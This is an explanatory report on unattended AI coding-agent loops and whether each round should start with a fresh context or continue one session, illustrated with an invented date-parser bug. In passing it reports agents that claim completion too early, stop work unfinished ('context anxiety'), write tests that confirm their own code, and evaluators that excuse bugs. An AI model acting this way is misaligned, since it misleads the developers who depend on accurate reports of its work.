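# Fresh context or one continuing session in unattended AI agent loops

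## How an unattended agent loop works and what each round inherits

An unattended agent loop is a program that runs an AI agent on the same task repeatedly, with no person checking the work between attempts. Software developers use such loops mainly for jobs that can run overnight, such as repairing failing tests or moving a large code base from one library to another. The best-known version is a one-line script that the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025 and named "Ralph" after a character in *The Simpsons*. By May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both built loops into their coding tools, and in June the practice became known as "loop engineering". *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reports autonomous loops in 217 of the 36,710 software repositories searched, so the practice was still rare, at least in public code.

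People who build these loops disagree about how much each attempt should inherit from the last. In a fresh-context design, the agent starts each attempt with an empty conversation and learns about earlier work only from files. In a persistent-session design, the agent continues the same conversation across attempts, with the history either kept whole or summarised. Others think memory is the wrong thing to argue about, and that a loop's success depends on the check that decides whether the work is done.

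### Agents, contexts and rounds

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools, so that its output can open a file, change a line of code, or run a command. *Prompting*, part of OpenAI's manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a cycle in which the program calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and calls the model again, until the task is complete or the user cancels it. Anthropic's equivalent of Codex is Claude Code. In ordinary use, a person then checks the result and writes the next prompt, as Osmani recounts in *Practical Loop Engineering*. An unattended loop automates both the checking and the prompting.

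The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output: the instructions, the conversation so far, every file the agent has opened and every result a tool has returned. The model keeps nothing between calls, so its next output can't draw on anything from earlier calls that is missing from the context. The context window limits the length of this text, which is measured in tokens (fragments of words). In 2025, Huntley put the usable amount at about 170,000 tokens. Agents use that up quickly. In a demonstration by Isabella He (2026) in *Context engineering*, a guide for Anthropic's developers, an agent had to read eight review articles on ageing research that totalled about 329,000 tokens.

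The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. The word "loop" is ambiguous here because the harness already contains one, the cycle of calling the model and running its tools. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, separates that inner cycle from the outer loop that a person designs around it, while Lulla and colleagues call the inner cycle the "agent loop". In this report, "agent loop" means the outer loop, because that is the one that matters for unattended work. A round is one pass of the outer loop, from when the agent receives the prompt to when it tries to stop, and may contain dozens of tool calls.

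A loop also needs a stop condition and an evaluator that checks whether the condition holds. The evaluator may be a test suite, a second model or a measurement of the outside world. Macedo lists five ways for a loop to end (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted) and insists that running out of budget never counts as success. Of the fifty published loops that Macedo classified by hand, 74 per cent had named end states. Loops can also end in ways nobody designed. Wojcik, in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, describes loops that hung all night because the agent had asked for permission and no one was there to grant it, or because the account had run out of credit and no error message appeared.

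### A date test that fails overnight

An invented example will help compare the designs. In one test, a firm's billing program is given the text "31 January 2026" and should return a due date of 31 January, but it returns 30 January. A neighbouring test using 15 January passes. The bug is in the date parser, the code that converts written dates into stored ones, which caps every month at 30 days. At ten in the evening, a programmer starts an agent loop with instructions to make the date test pass, break nothing else and keep notes in NOTES.md, then goes home.

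In round one, the agent runs the tests and finds a date of 30 January, which is one day early. Time-zone mistakes often cause this, because midnight in one zone is still the previous evening in another. The agent changes the test's time-zone setup and runs the test again, but gets the same date. Before stopping, it writes three sentences in NOTES.md, saying that the cause is the test's time-zone setup, that the parser is fine, and that the remaining failure comes from the test machine.

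NOTES.md is a handoff, meaning the notes, task lists and other files that one session leaves for the next. Its diagnosis becomes a carried-over assumption if later rounds act on it without testing it again. The remark about the test machine is a rationalisation because it excuses a failure, and a later round may treat the excuse as settled. If the new time-zone setup breaks a reminder e-mail that used to go out at the right hour, that is a regression, the loss of something that worked in an earlier round.

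### The shell loop

Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives the technique in its purest form as one line for the Unix command shell:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The first part tells the shell to repeat without end. The middle part reads the file PROMPT.md and passes its text to the agent program. When the agent finishes, its process exits, and the shell starts a new one that reads the same file and has no access to the old conversation. The choice of agent hardly matters. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* reproduces the line from the July 2025 post, which is the same except that it starts Amp, a rival coding agent. In this bare form, the loop runs until somebody interrupts it. Wojcik's version also stops after a maximum number of rounds or when the agent prints a phrase indicating that no tasks are left.

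Anything needed after a round ends must therefore be saved to disk. Huntley, who used his loop to build a new programming language, has the agent read a folder of specifications and a prioritised task list, fix_plan.md, in each round. The agent picks the item it considers most important, searches the code to see whether the feature already exists, writes it if it doesn't, runs the tests for that unit, updates the list and commits the change to git, a version-control system. Another file, AGENT.md, holds instructions for building and running the project, and the agent may add to it when it discovers a better command. Huntley also asks for a comment beside each test explaining why the test matters, because the agent won't have that reasoning in its context in later rounds. He starts each round with a fresh context because, in his experience, output gets worse as the context window fills.

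He supervised the agent more closely than the script suggests. He watched the output for patterns of bad behaviour, and he has deleted the task list several times and had the agent write a new one from the code and the specifications. In his planning prompt, he also warns the agent that the existing list may be incorrect.

In the date example, round two of a shell loop inherits PROMPT.md, NOTES.md and the changed time-zone setup in the code. It doesn't inherit the test output or the reasoning that led from "one day early" to "time zone", so it has the diagnosis only as a statement without evidence.

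### The stop-hook plugin

Anthropic distributes a plugin for Claude Code under the same name, and it works quite differently. It relies on a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session. A stop hook runs whenever the agent has finished responding. The developer osisdie, in *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, takes the plugin's 191-line script apart:

1. The user supplies a prompt, a maximum number of rounds and a completion phrase such as "DONE". A small state file in the project folder holds all of these, with a round counter.
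2. The agent works until it tries to finish, and the harness runs the hook.
3. If there is no state file, or if it belongs to another session, the hook lets the agent stop.
4. If the counter has reached the maximum, the hook deletes the state file and lets the agent stop.
5. Otherwise the hook searches the agent's last message for the completion phrase between two special tags. On an exact match the loop ends.
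6. If the phrase is missing, the hook adds one to the counter and returns the decision "block", with the original prompt as the reason.

According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a block prevents the agent from stopping and continues the conversation. A safety cap ends the turn after eight continuations in a row, but every tool call resets the count, so an agent that keeps calling tools never reaches it. The continued conversation is the only difference between Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* and the shell loop. The *Ralph Loop* page says that file changes and git history survive from one round to the next, which is equally true of the shell loop, but it doesn't mention the conversation. Wojcik, reading the same script, concluded that in round seven the agent still has round three in its context, including any bad decisions.

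The plugin's evaluator also checks very little. Its script compares two strings and never runs the date test, so an agent that prints "DONE" too early ends the loop. An agent that doesn't print it receives the same prompt again, with the round number but no information about what is still wrong. The agent can learn that only from tests it chooses to run.

For the date test, round two begins with everything from round one, including the failing output, the inference about time zones, the edit that changed nothing, and the notes. The old transcript also contains the line showing that the 15 January test passed, which is evidence against the time zone diagnosis and appears a few thousand tokens before it.

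### Goal modes

Codex gained a built-in loop in version 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026. The user starts it by typing `/goal` and an outcome. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop and noted that it seemed to consist mainly of two prompts that the harness injects at the end of a turn. OpenAI deliberately chose to keep the loop in one persistent session. *Using Goals in Codex* explains that a goal belongs to one thread, or session, because the thread contains the relevant context: the files Codex has inspected, the commands it has run, the logs, and its earlier reasoning.

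Codex starts another turn only when the thread is idle, no user message is waiting, and the goal is active and within its budget. If a continuation turn makes no tool call, the harness suppresses the next one to keep the agent from looping without acting. When the budget runs out, the agent must stop substantive work and summarise its progress and what is blocking it. The continuation prompt requires the agent to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results or benchmark output, before marking the goal complete, so the same model that did the work also checks it, in the same thread.

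According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the Claude Code harness sends the completion condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model after each turn. That model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Met" and "impossible" end the goal, while "not yet met" starts another turn with the reason as guidance for the agent. The smaller model judges only what the conversation already contains, because it cannot run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, and to state what must not change along the way. Users who want a stricter check can write their own stop hook, which may run a script.

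In the date example, the verdict after round one would be "not yet met", with a reason such as "the test still returns 30 January". That reason is correct and useful, but it doesn't give the cause. Because the smaller model reads the same conversation, it could just as easily write that the time-zone setup still needs work, which would seem to confirm the agent's mistake.

### Compaction

A session that never ends will eventually overflow its context window. The standard remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and the session continues from there. OpenAI says Codex may do this automatically on longer tasks, keeping relevant information and discarding less relevant details, and can do so repeatedly. Claude Code clears the goal if compaction cannot resolve a context overflow.

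Isabella He describes the version of compaction that Anthropic offers to developers, which starts at 150,000 tokens by default. It summarizes the whole transcript, including user messages, the agent's own words, tool calls, tool results and any earlier summaries, so after several compactions the agent is working from a summary of summaries. She calls the method lossy by design and warns that an aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance appears only later. The line about 15 January is such a detail. A reasonable summary of round one might read "date test fails; cause is time-zone setup; fix in progress", which would leave the persistent session with about as much information as NOTES.md.

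Anthropic also offers developers a lighter tool that clears old tool results and leaves everything else in place. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. The agent can fetch the data again by repeating the call. But clearing results matters for errors, because the agent's conclusions stay in the context after the results they were based on are gone.

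### Four channels from one round to the next

Information from one round can reach a later one through the transcript, a summary of the transcript, files and code, or the evaluator's feedback. The designs differ in which of these channels they allow.

| Design | Transcript | Summary of it | Files and code | Evaluator's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell loop | Closed | Closed | Open | None, unless a script or the agent saves it to a file |
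| Stop-hook plugin | Open until compaction | Open after compaction | Open | The original prompt and a round number |
| Codex goal mode | Open until compaction | Open after compaction | Open | The working model's own audit, in the same thread |
| Claude Code goal mode | Open until compaction | Open after compaction | Open | A second model's verdict and reason |

Every loop design must carry files from one round to the next, because the code is the product. If round one changes a time-zone setting, it stays changed in round two, even if the conversation is discarded. Fresh context removes only the transcript, including any bad reasoning and the evidence that might correct it.

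Notes in a file are also a kind of summary, written by the same model that misread the failure. They differ from a compaction summary mainly in that people can access them more easily. Wojcik values his progress file as explicit state that anyone can audit. But Lulla and colleagues found that nearly all the repositories with loops had committed the configuration that starts the loops, while almost none had committed the state files, so in practice the audit may have to happen on the developer's own machine.

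### What a reviewer could have caught

The programmer could have found the mistake in a few minutes if she had checked after round one. The 15 January test passed under the same time-zone setup, but a setup that pushed midnight into the previous day would have moved both dates. Changing the setup also made no difference to the result, which counts against the diagnosis, yet the agent recorded the change in its notes as a half-finished repair. The agent also ruled out the parser in its notes, although the log shows no command that tested the parser by itself. Giving the parser "31 January 2026" directly would have returned 30 January, showing that the parser was at fault.

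The correction would also have been easy in a shell loop. She could have deleted the three sentences from NOTES.md, undone the time-zone edit and started round two without them. In a persistent session she would have had to make the same changes and also deal with the wrong diagnosis in the context. She could have told the agent in a new message that the diagnosis was wrong, which would have left the old reasoning in the context, or cleared the conversation and lost everything else the agent had learned in round one.

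## The case for starting each round with an empty context

In the date example, a programmer who noticed the mistake could correct a shell loop by deleting three sentences. Supporters of fresh contexts think an empty context improves the next round even when nobody corrects anything. Huntley is the best known of them. Dex Horthy, who founded the coding-tools company HumanLayer, saw him present the technique in June 2025 and has promoted it since. Matt Pocock (2026) made the bluntest attack on Anthropic's plugin in *Why the Anthropic Ralph plugin sucks (use a bash loop instead)*.

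### Every round starts from a known state

Huntley thinks of the context window as an array in memory, which a programmer should fill deliberately. His loop loads the same plan and specification files at the start of every round, which he calls deterministic allocation. The model's output still varies, but the starting input differs between rounds only where a file has changed, and anyone can inspect the files.

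The agent also rereads the original instructions in full each round, with no older goals in its context. In the podcast interview *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley describes developers who ask for a pink website, then ask for an API (an interface for other programs) in the same chat and get pink endpoints. *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)*, a third party's notes on a video by Huntley and Horthy, gives the rule as one activity and one goal per context window. A long session may contain two or three goals, some already met, and the model can lose track of which are finished.

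This argument is strongest when a loop works through a list of different items, and weaker when it repeats one task, as in the date test. Anthropic's plugin also repeats the prompt, but keeps the earlier conversation in context.

### A short context works better than a full one

Pocock divides the context window into a "smart zone", the first 40 per cent, and a "dumb zone", the rest, where the model makes mistakes. In his plugin example, the window is about 20 per cent full after one round, 35 per cent after two and 50 per cent after three, so every later round takes place in the dumb zone. A shell loop instead starts each round with an empty context.

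Pocock's explanation is that the number of relationships between tokens grows quadratically. When a 200,000-token window goes from 20 to 50 per cent full, it goes from 40,000 tokens to 100,000, which multiplies the number of pairs by 6.25. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how many more mistakes the model will make. Pocock also gives no measurements for the 40 per cent line, and he admits that people argue about where it lies.

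Other supporters put the threshold elsewhere. Huntley told his interviewers that models get worse somewhere past 60 or 70 per cent of the context window. He had earlier noticed Claude 3.7's output deteriorating at 147,000 to 152,000 tokens, about three-quarters of its advertised window. Horthy (2025), in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, tries to keep the window between 40 and 60 per cent full, which is mostly inside Pocock's dumb zone. All three have watched long sessions go wrong, which deserves some weight. Their thresholds are rules of thumb, probably for different models and different work.

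Starting with an empty context also doesn't stop it from filling up during the round. When Huntley first got his compiler running, the compilation errors alone filled Claude's context window. He had to give the error file to another model, Gemini, and ask it for a plan.

### No summariser decides what survives

Huntley objects to compaction more than to any other part of the persistent design. "Compaction is the devil," he said in a video quoted by Sawers (2026), in *Unpacking the ‘unpossible’ AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum*. He compares it to downloading a video and uploading it again a thousand times. Each pass loses some information, and nobody chooses which. If the specification is lost, he says, the model starts making things up. O'Reilly adds that the model's output won't show the user what was lost and will sound as confident as before. Huntley therefore keeps each round small enough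 that compaction never happens.

The danger is narrower than the Jenga comparison suggests. A specification saved in a file survives compaction, and an agent in a persistent session can open it again. The risk is that the agent works from the summary instead of rereading the file. A shell loop removes that risk for the prompt and any file the prompt loads, but not for progress notes, which are also summaries.

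Horthy's position is milder, and in practice he recommends what he calls "intentional compaction". As the context window fills, he has the agent write the goal, the approach, the completed steps and the current failure to a file called progress.md, then starts a new session from that file. He also reads the documents that pass between sessions, so he can reject a bad one. An unattended loop loses most of that advantage because nobody reads progress.md before the next round begins.

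### A bad line of reasoning ends with its session

Wojcik argues that if the agent makes a bad assumption in round two, the plugin carries it forward and the shell loop doesn't. Horthy ranks incorrect information as the worst problem a context can have, followed by missing information and then noise. If that order is right, emptying the context is worthwhile even though it removes useful information along with the incorrect. Horthy bases the ranking on his experience and reports no test of it.

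Horthy's best example involves a bug in BAML, a programming language whose code base ran to 300,000 lines. He asked Claude to research the bug, and it concluded that the code was correct. Horthy threw away the research document and started a new session with more guidance. The second attempt led to a fix that a BAML maintainer approved by the next morning. The example shows how a fresh start can rescue a task, but Horthy also discarded the written conclusion and told the new session more about where to look, and any of these three changes could have made the difference.

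Wojcik also saw errors that fresh starts didn't correct. His agent would write a browser test that looked for an element by the wrong name, then change the name to another wrong one, because it was working from a page structure that didn't exist. This used up round after round with no progress.

These supporters came closest to a direct comparison on 1 January 2026, when Horthy and Huntley ran the shell loop and the plugin on the same side project in a live stream. Five days later, according to HumanLayer's history of the technique, Horthy still hadn't checked which of the resulting programs, if any, solved his problem. Most of his other complaints about the plugin were about its engineering. For instance, it failed cryptically unless he switched off permission checks, a problem that has no bearing on whether a session should continue.

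### What a fresh-context loop needs

A new agent has only what it can read to work from, so this design depends on a written specification. Huntley develops his in a long conversation with the model before any coding starts, then has the model write it up as one file per topic. Every round loads the specification again, so a mistake in it affects all of them, and restarting the agent doesn't help. Huntley was a month into building his programming language, CURSED, before he noticed that the specification defined one keyword in two contradictory ways.

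The task for each round must also be small. Horthy says the point of the technique is to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows", not to run forever. BAML's *Ralph Wiggum under the hood* (2025), the notes to a podcast episode with Huntley, advises developers to limit the work instead of urging the model to continue. Huntley's rule is one item per round, but he allows it to loosen as a project matures, and in his published prompt for CURSED he asks for the ten most important things.

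The agent has to record its progress in files and version control, which also lets the developer undo a bad round by resetting the code to an earlier commit. Under Wojcik's prompt, the agent marks an unclear task BLOCKED and moves on, which keeps it from working on a guess for three rounds.

Finally, a machine must be able to check the result. Huntley uses the term "back pressure" for anything that automatically rejects bad code, such as a compiler, a type checker, a test or a security scanner. The check has to be fast, because the loop waits for it in every round, and its output should be short. The notes on the Huntley and Horthy video recommend a test script that prints only failures, since the agent can miss the one line it needs in a long report.

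Sawers describes a loop that fits all these conditions well. Chris Tate of the software company Vercel set it up to move a code base from one testing tool, Jest, to another, Vitest. The loop could finish only when the tests passed, a Vitest configuration file existed, the old Jest file was gone and no code imported Jest. Tate also capped the number of rounds, the tokens and the cost.

### When the second agent would diagnose the date fault again

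The date test meets most of these conditions. It is one small task with a clear check that the agent can run in seconds in a fresh round. Whether the agent looks for the cause again in round two depends mainly on NOTES.md and on the instructions in PROMPT.md for using it.

Suppose round one had left only observations: the 31 January test returns 30 January, the 15 January test passes, and changing the time-zone setup made no difference. The second agent would have to find an explanation itself and, with evidence against time zones, would probably try the parser fairly soon.

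If round one had left no notes, the second agent would also start from the test results. But it is the same model, so it may again attribute a date that is one day early to time zones. Suppose each round has a 30 per cent chance of testing the parser. If the rounds were independent, the chance that at least one of five would test it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because an empty context gives the agent another try but does not remove whatever led the model to time zones in round one.

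In the example, the bad reasoning ended with its session, but its conclusion is still in NOTES.md. An agent that reads the file first therefore has a finished diagnosis before it has run anything. Its easiest next step is to adjust the test machine, the cause given in the notes, or to mark the task BLOCKED, after which later rounds might not touch it.

A better prompt could change this by telling the agent to reproduce the failure before opening the notes and to treat any stated cause as a guess. Huntley's planning prompt already tells the agent to treat the task list that way. AI Engineer's profile of Horthy makes the general point that investigating the code afresh takes time but gives engineers an account they can check, even when the existing documents are out of date. The programmer would pay for the same investigation in every round, but it would be worth it for a fault like this one.

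### Where supporters advise against it

Huntley doesn't recommend leaving the loop alone. "You really want to babysit this thing," he said in the video that Sawers quotes. In *everything is a ralph loop*, he suggests running the rounds by hand or adding a pause so that the developer must press a key before the next task. He supervised CURSED closely, so it is evidence for fresh contexts combined with an expert supervisor, and we don't know how far the loop would have got without him. He also now uses a persistent session, at least for repairs. In the podcast interview, he said that his own agents now release code without review, and that when something breaks, the error goes back into the active session to be fixed.

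Huntley also concedes that the loop is "incredibly inefficient" because it reloads the specifications every round. Starting empty causes some errors, too. Each new agent has to search the code to learn what exists, and if it misses a feature, it builds that feature again. Huntley added an instruction not to assume that something is missing, but he still calls this unpredictability the technique's Achilles' heel. Some mornings he wakes up to code that doesn't compile.

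Most supporters restrict the loop to new projects. Huntley says there is "no way in heck" he would use it on an existing code base, and he expects it to get a new one about 90 per cent finished. Horthy, in *Dex Horthy on Ralph, RPI, and escaping the "Dumb Zone"*, gives the same figure for a hackathon where his team ran loops overnight to copy six sponsors' products. He prefers separate research, planning and coding stages for established software, because he has to understand the code if it fails at three in the morning. He once let a loop tidy an existing code base for six hours. His colleagues liked the result, but it soon conflicted with their other changes and they never merged it. HumanLayer now runs such loops for one round a night and merges each small change as it arrives.

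The loop also does badly when nobody has settled what the result should be. Horthy had one loop write specifications for a personal productivity tool and another build it, and he read neither the specifications nor the code. The output "sucked", and the specifications were far from what he wanted. He concluded that the technique is wrong for exploratory work. The BAML notes add another exception for tasks that need a long unbroken context and offer only weak feedback. This exception is significant because debugging a fault that is hard to reproduce can be such a task.

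Wojcik agrees with the argument against the plugin and has mostly stopped using the shell loop too. He once set it to run for 50 rounds overnight and couldn't tell in the morning what needed fixing. He suspects a small drift in each commit had added up. The tests passed, but the agent had written them to check what it had built, which wasn't always what he needed. He still uses the loop for updating dependencies, simple project setup and specifications that leave nothing to interpret. For everything else, he uses one session to write the code and a second, with a fresh context and a stronger model, to review it.

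## The case for keeping one session going

Like Wojcik, several companies that sell agents prefer to write all of a task's code in one session. They argue mainly that a transcript contains details that a handoff leaves out because its writer didn't know they would matter.

In the date test, for example, suppose the agent finds the parser's 30-day cap and raises it to 31. It then notices that the parser accepts 31 February, so it writes a longer fix that looks up the length of each month. In a persistent session, the failed short fix is still in the transcript. An agent with an empty context sees only the longer code. If its prompt tells it to simplify, it may restore the short fix, which would still pass the date test. A comment or a February test would prevent this, and Huntley asks his agent for such comments. But the agent would have to guess which of its decisions a later reader will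 question.

Similarly, the transcript shows that the time-zone edit from round one was an experiment that changed nothing, but in the files it looks like part of the program unless the next agent checks the version history.

### Decisions that never reach the notes

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, came to favor one continuing session after watching agents try to share work. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines an agent that splits the job of cloning the game Flappy Bird between two helpers. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Copying the user's request to both helpers doesn't solve the problem, because earlier messages and tool calls may also affect what the request means. Yan therefore wants agents to share the full record of their work. Even then, two helpers working at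 the same time may choose clashing visual styles, since neither can see what the other is doing. "Actions carry implicit decisions," he writes, and conflicting decisions give bad results. He would use a single agent with one continuous context by default.

Yan argued against parallel work, whereas a shell loop runs its rounds one after another. The agent in the second round can read the first round's code and copy its style, so the clash between bird and background is less likely. But it can't see why the first agent wrote the code that way or which alternatives it rejected, so this part of Yan's argument fully applies to loops.

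He offers no measurements and admits that the Flappy Bird example may seem contrived. The editing tools of 2024 provide better evidence. Many coding products, including Devin, had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file from that description. This handoff often failed because slight ambiguities in the description led the small model to make the wrong edit, even though the large model had written the description for it. By mid-2025, products more often had one model decide on the edit and make it in a single step. However, the small model was weaker than the one giving it instructions, while the next round in a shell loop isn't run by a weaker model.

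Cognition later tried something closer to a shell loop's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries to files without being asked, and the company hoped these could replace some of Devin's own memory system. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and that Devin performed worse when it relied on them alone. Sometimes the agent spent more tokens on the summaries than on the problem. Cognition gives no figures and thinks better prompting would improve the notes, but it went back to its old system despite having a reason to want the simpler design. Cognition had built the old system specifically for summarising, so the result favours careful compaction over improvised notes. It doesn't show how either would compare with a full transcript.

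Ten months after his first article, Yan had softened his view of using multiple agents, but not of letting more than one write. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes Cognition's working systems, in which several agents may give advice but only one changes the code. When that agent consults a second model, giving the second model a copy of the whole context works reasonably well, because a selection may leave out something it needs.

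Yan makes an exception for review. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and the company found that it works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan explains this partly by saying that a long context leads to worse decisions, the same reason Pocock and Huntley give for restarting the coding agent too. Yan accepts that drawback for the coding agent, presumably because he thinks losing its decisions would be worse.

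### Failed attempts as evidence

Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, has a different reason for keeping the history. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) advises leaving failed actions and their error messages in the context, rather than cleaning up the transcript or resetting the model to try again, as developers are often tempted to do. "Erasing failure removes evidence," he writes. A model chooses its next action based on the text in its context, and in his experience a visible failure makes it less likely to choose a similar action.

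If he is right, a persistent session should become more likely to succeed with every failed round. Suppose, for illustration, that a round has a 30 per cent chance of testing the date parser. Three independent rounds would give a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them does. If each visible failure raised the chance, from 30 to 45 and then 60 per cent, the total would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.4, or about 85 per cent. But if the agent became more attached to its time-zone theory and the chance fell to 20 and then 10 per cent, the total would be about 50 per cent, and keeping the transcript would be worse than running independent rounds.

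Ji bases his advice on experience. Manus had rebuilt its agent framework four times by then, and he says his team learned its lessons from testing across millions of users, but he reports no comparison between runs with and without the failures. He also describes an opposing effect, in which models imitate the pattern of actions in their context. When Manus reviews a batch of twenty résumés, it often repeats similar actions because the context is full of them, even when they no longer suit the case. He recommends slightly varying the wording and format of the records.

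These two observations are compatible if the agent recognizes when an attempt has failed. An error message makes that easy. It is harder in the date test, because the time-zone edit produced the same wrong date without an error. The agent recorded the edit as a half-finished repair, which may encourage it to try more edits of the same kind.

In *The State of Context Engineering*, Drew Breunig (2026), who writes about how developers manage context, retells a case in which a long run of failure didn't help the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the 1996 game *Pokémon Red*, in which the player must give a thirsty guard lemonade. In a 2004 remake, the guard wants tea, and Gemini spent many hours looking for tea. Breunig calls this context poisoning, meaning that a false statement gets into the context and the model can't get past it. The case is a good counterexample to Ji but a weak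 argument for restarting, because the tea probably came from what the model had learned about the remake in training, and a new session could have produced the same mistake.

Manus has also changed its design since Ji's article. Schmid (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that Manus revised its harness that year to deal with "context rot", the decline in a model's output as its context gets longer. Ji had warned that performance tends to fall beyond a certain length. His advice to keep failures in the context therefore applies only up to some length, which he doesn't specify.

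### Context anxiety and Anthropic's resets

The most detailed account of a team moving from fresh contexts to one session comes from an engineer at Anthropic who wanted Claude to build whole applications without human help. In the team's earlier harness, which resembled a shell loop, one agent broke the specification into a task list. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session, which began with an empty context.

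The harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its perceived context limit, a behaviour developers call "context anxiety". Compaction wasn't enough to stop it. According to the engineer, this is because compaction lets the same agent continue with a shorter history but doesn't give it a clean slate. A reset does, so resets became essential to the harness. They also made it more complicated and slower, used extra tokens, and left each new agent dependent on the handoff.

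Cognition saw the same behaviour in Devin and fixed it differently. Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, so it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt, but then found that it worked better to enable the model's one-million-token window and cap use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally with its history intact, which suggests that the problem was its estimate of the remaining space and had little to do with the old reasoning in the transcript. Anthropic's need for resets is therefore weak evidence that inherited reasoning does harm.

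The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early. The engineer dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session across the whole build, with automatic compaction when the context got too long. The new harness had three agents. A planner turned a prompt of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the running program. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning before it stopped excusing bugs. The generator still worked in "sprints" of one feature each, and before each sprint it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as done.

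In one test, the prompt was to build a program for making retro video games. The planner expanded it into 16 features over ten sprints, and the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The engineer could play the resulting game, although one wall was too high to jump. A single agent given the same prompt produced a game that didn't respond to any input. The comparison is weak evidence about continuous sessions, because the full harness also had a planner and an evaluator and cost more than twenty times as much.

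The harness was slow and expensive, so the engineer tried to simplify it. The first attempt cut many parts at once and performed worse than the original. The engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so the next attempt removed one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the engineer expected it to need less support, which was another reason to simplify. The engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator from the end of every sprint to the end of the run, but kept the planner because without it the generator started coding straight away and built a less complete application.

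With this smaller harness, Opus 4.6 built a browser-based music-production program. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, but the program lacked basic functions. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and a later check found that the record button captured no sound.

### Assumptions that go stale

The engineer concluded from these changes that every component of a harness is based on an assumption that the model can't do something alone. That assumption may be wrong from the start or become outdated when a better model arrives, so developers should retest it with each model release.

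Anthropic now uses the resets as its standard example of a harness feature that a newer model made unnecessary. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, says that the company ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, found that the model no longer wrapped up early, and concluded that the resets "had become dead weight". Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* calls them "just overhead". Both retell one observation that the company made about its own models, and the engineer's account is a little more cautious, saying that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed the behaviour. None of the three gives scores for the same builds with and without resets. The history is good evidence that one reason for resetting disappeared, but it doesn't show whether continuing produces better software. Huntley's other reasons for restarting, such as a known starting state, don't depend on context anxiety.

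The lesson also applies to the persistent design, which assumes that the model works well from a long, partly summarised history. The argument against handoffs assumes that models write poor notes, and that may also be becoming outdated. In the talk *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Anthropic engineer Martin (2026) compares the notes that two models kept while playing Pokémon. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote weak tactical notes and made little progress, while a later 4.6 model wrote more strategic ones and got further. Yan also says models have become better at distilling their context for others. If so, the losses Cognition found in Sonnet 4.5's notes should shrink with newer models.

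There is little evidence on the models of 2026. Martin ran twenty iterations of a model-training challenge with Opus 4.7 and a model from Anthropic's larger Mythos class. He reports strong results from the larger model but gives no scores, and his loop included a verifier with its own context. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* describes Cognition as trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. But Anthropic sells the model, and trusting a model to work overnight doesn't show which loop design suits it best.

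One user's observations complicate the idea that better models need fewer separate contexts. calv.info's *The Oracle and the Firm* credits a single compacted thread with keeping its work coherent and retaining small details that affect the whole job. But Claude Code has readily split work among sub-agents with their own contexts since at least Opus 4.1, and it does so far more with Fable 5.

Price also matters because it determines which model runs the loop. In a passage Willison quoted in August 2026, Breunig recalls that new models used to cost the same as earlier ones or less and "paper over most of your problems". Fable was so expensive that developers began to think about which work needed it. A team that runs its loop overnight on a cheaper model can't assume that Anthropic's experience with Opus applies, so it needs to check whether its own model stops early.

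### Forage V2 and its eight rounds

A research system called Forage also switched to continuing sessions, for a different reason. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes agents that collect data when nobody knows in advance how much there is to find, such as every desktop graphics card Nvidia released between 1990 and 2024. A Planner writes scripts to collect the items, and an Evaluator estimates how many exist and decides whether the collection is complete. Neither can see the other's code. In the first version, the agents had no memory between rounds and had to reconstruct their context from logs. In the second, each agent keeps its own session going for the whole run.

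Xie keeps the Evaluator in one session because its estimate keeps changing. In one run, the estimate started at 295 cards, fell to 262 after the Evaluator noticed that it had overcounted, then rose to 274 and stayed there. A log can store those numbers, but a session also retains the reasoning behind each revision. Xie argues that an Evaluator with this history can judge whether its estimate has settled, and so is less likely to accept the latest number without question. Supporters of fresh contexts worry that an agent's old conclusions will keep it from looking again. Xie seems to take that risk seriously, because in every round after the first he gives the Evaluator a fixed list of questions, including whether its estimate is still accurate and whether it is being too lenient.

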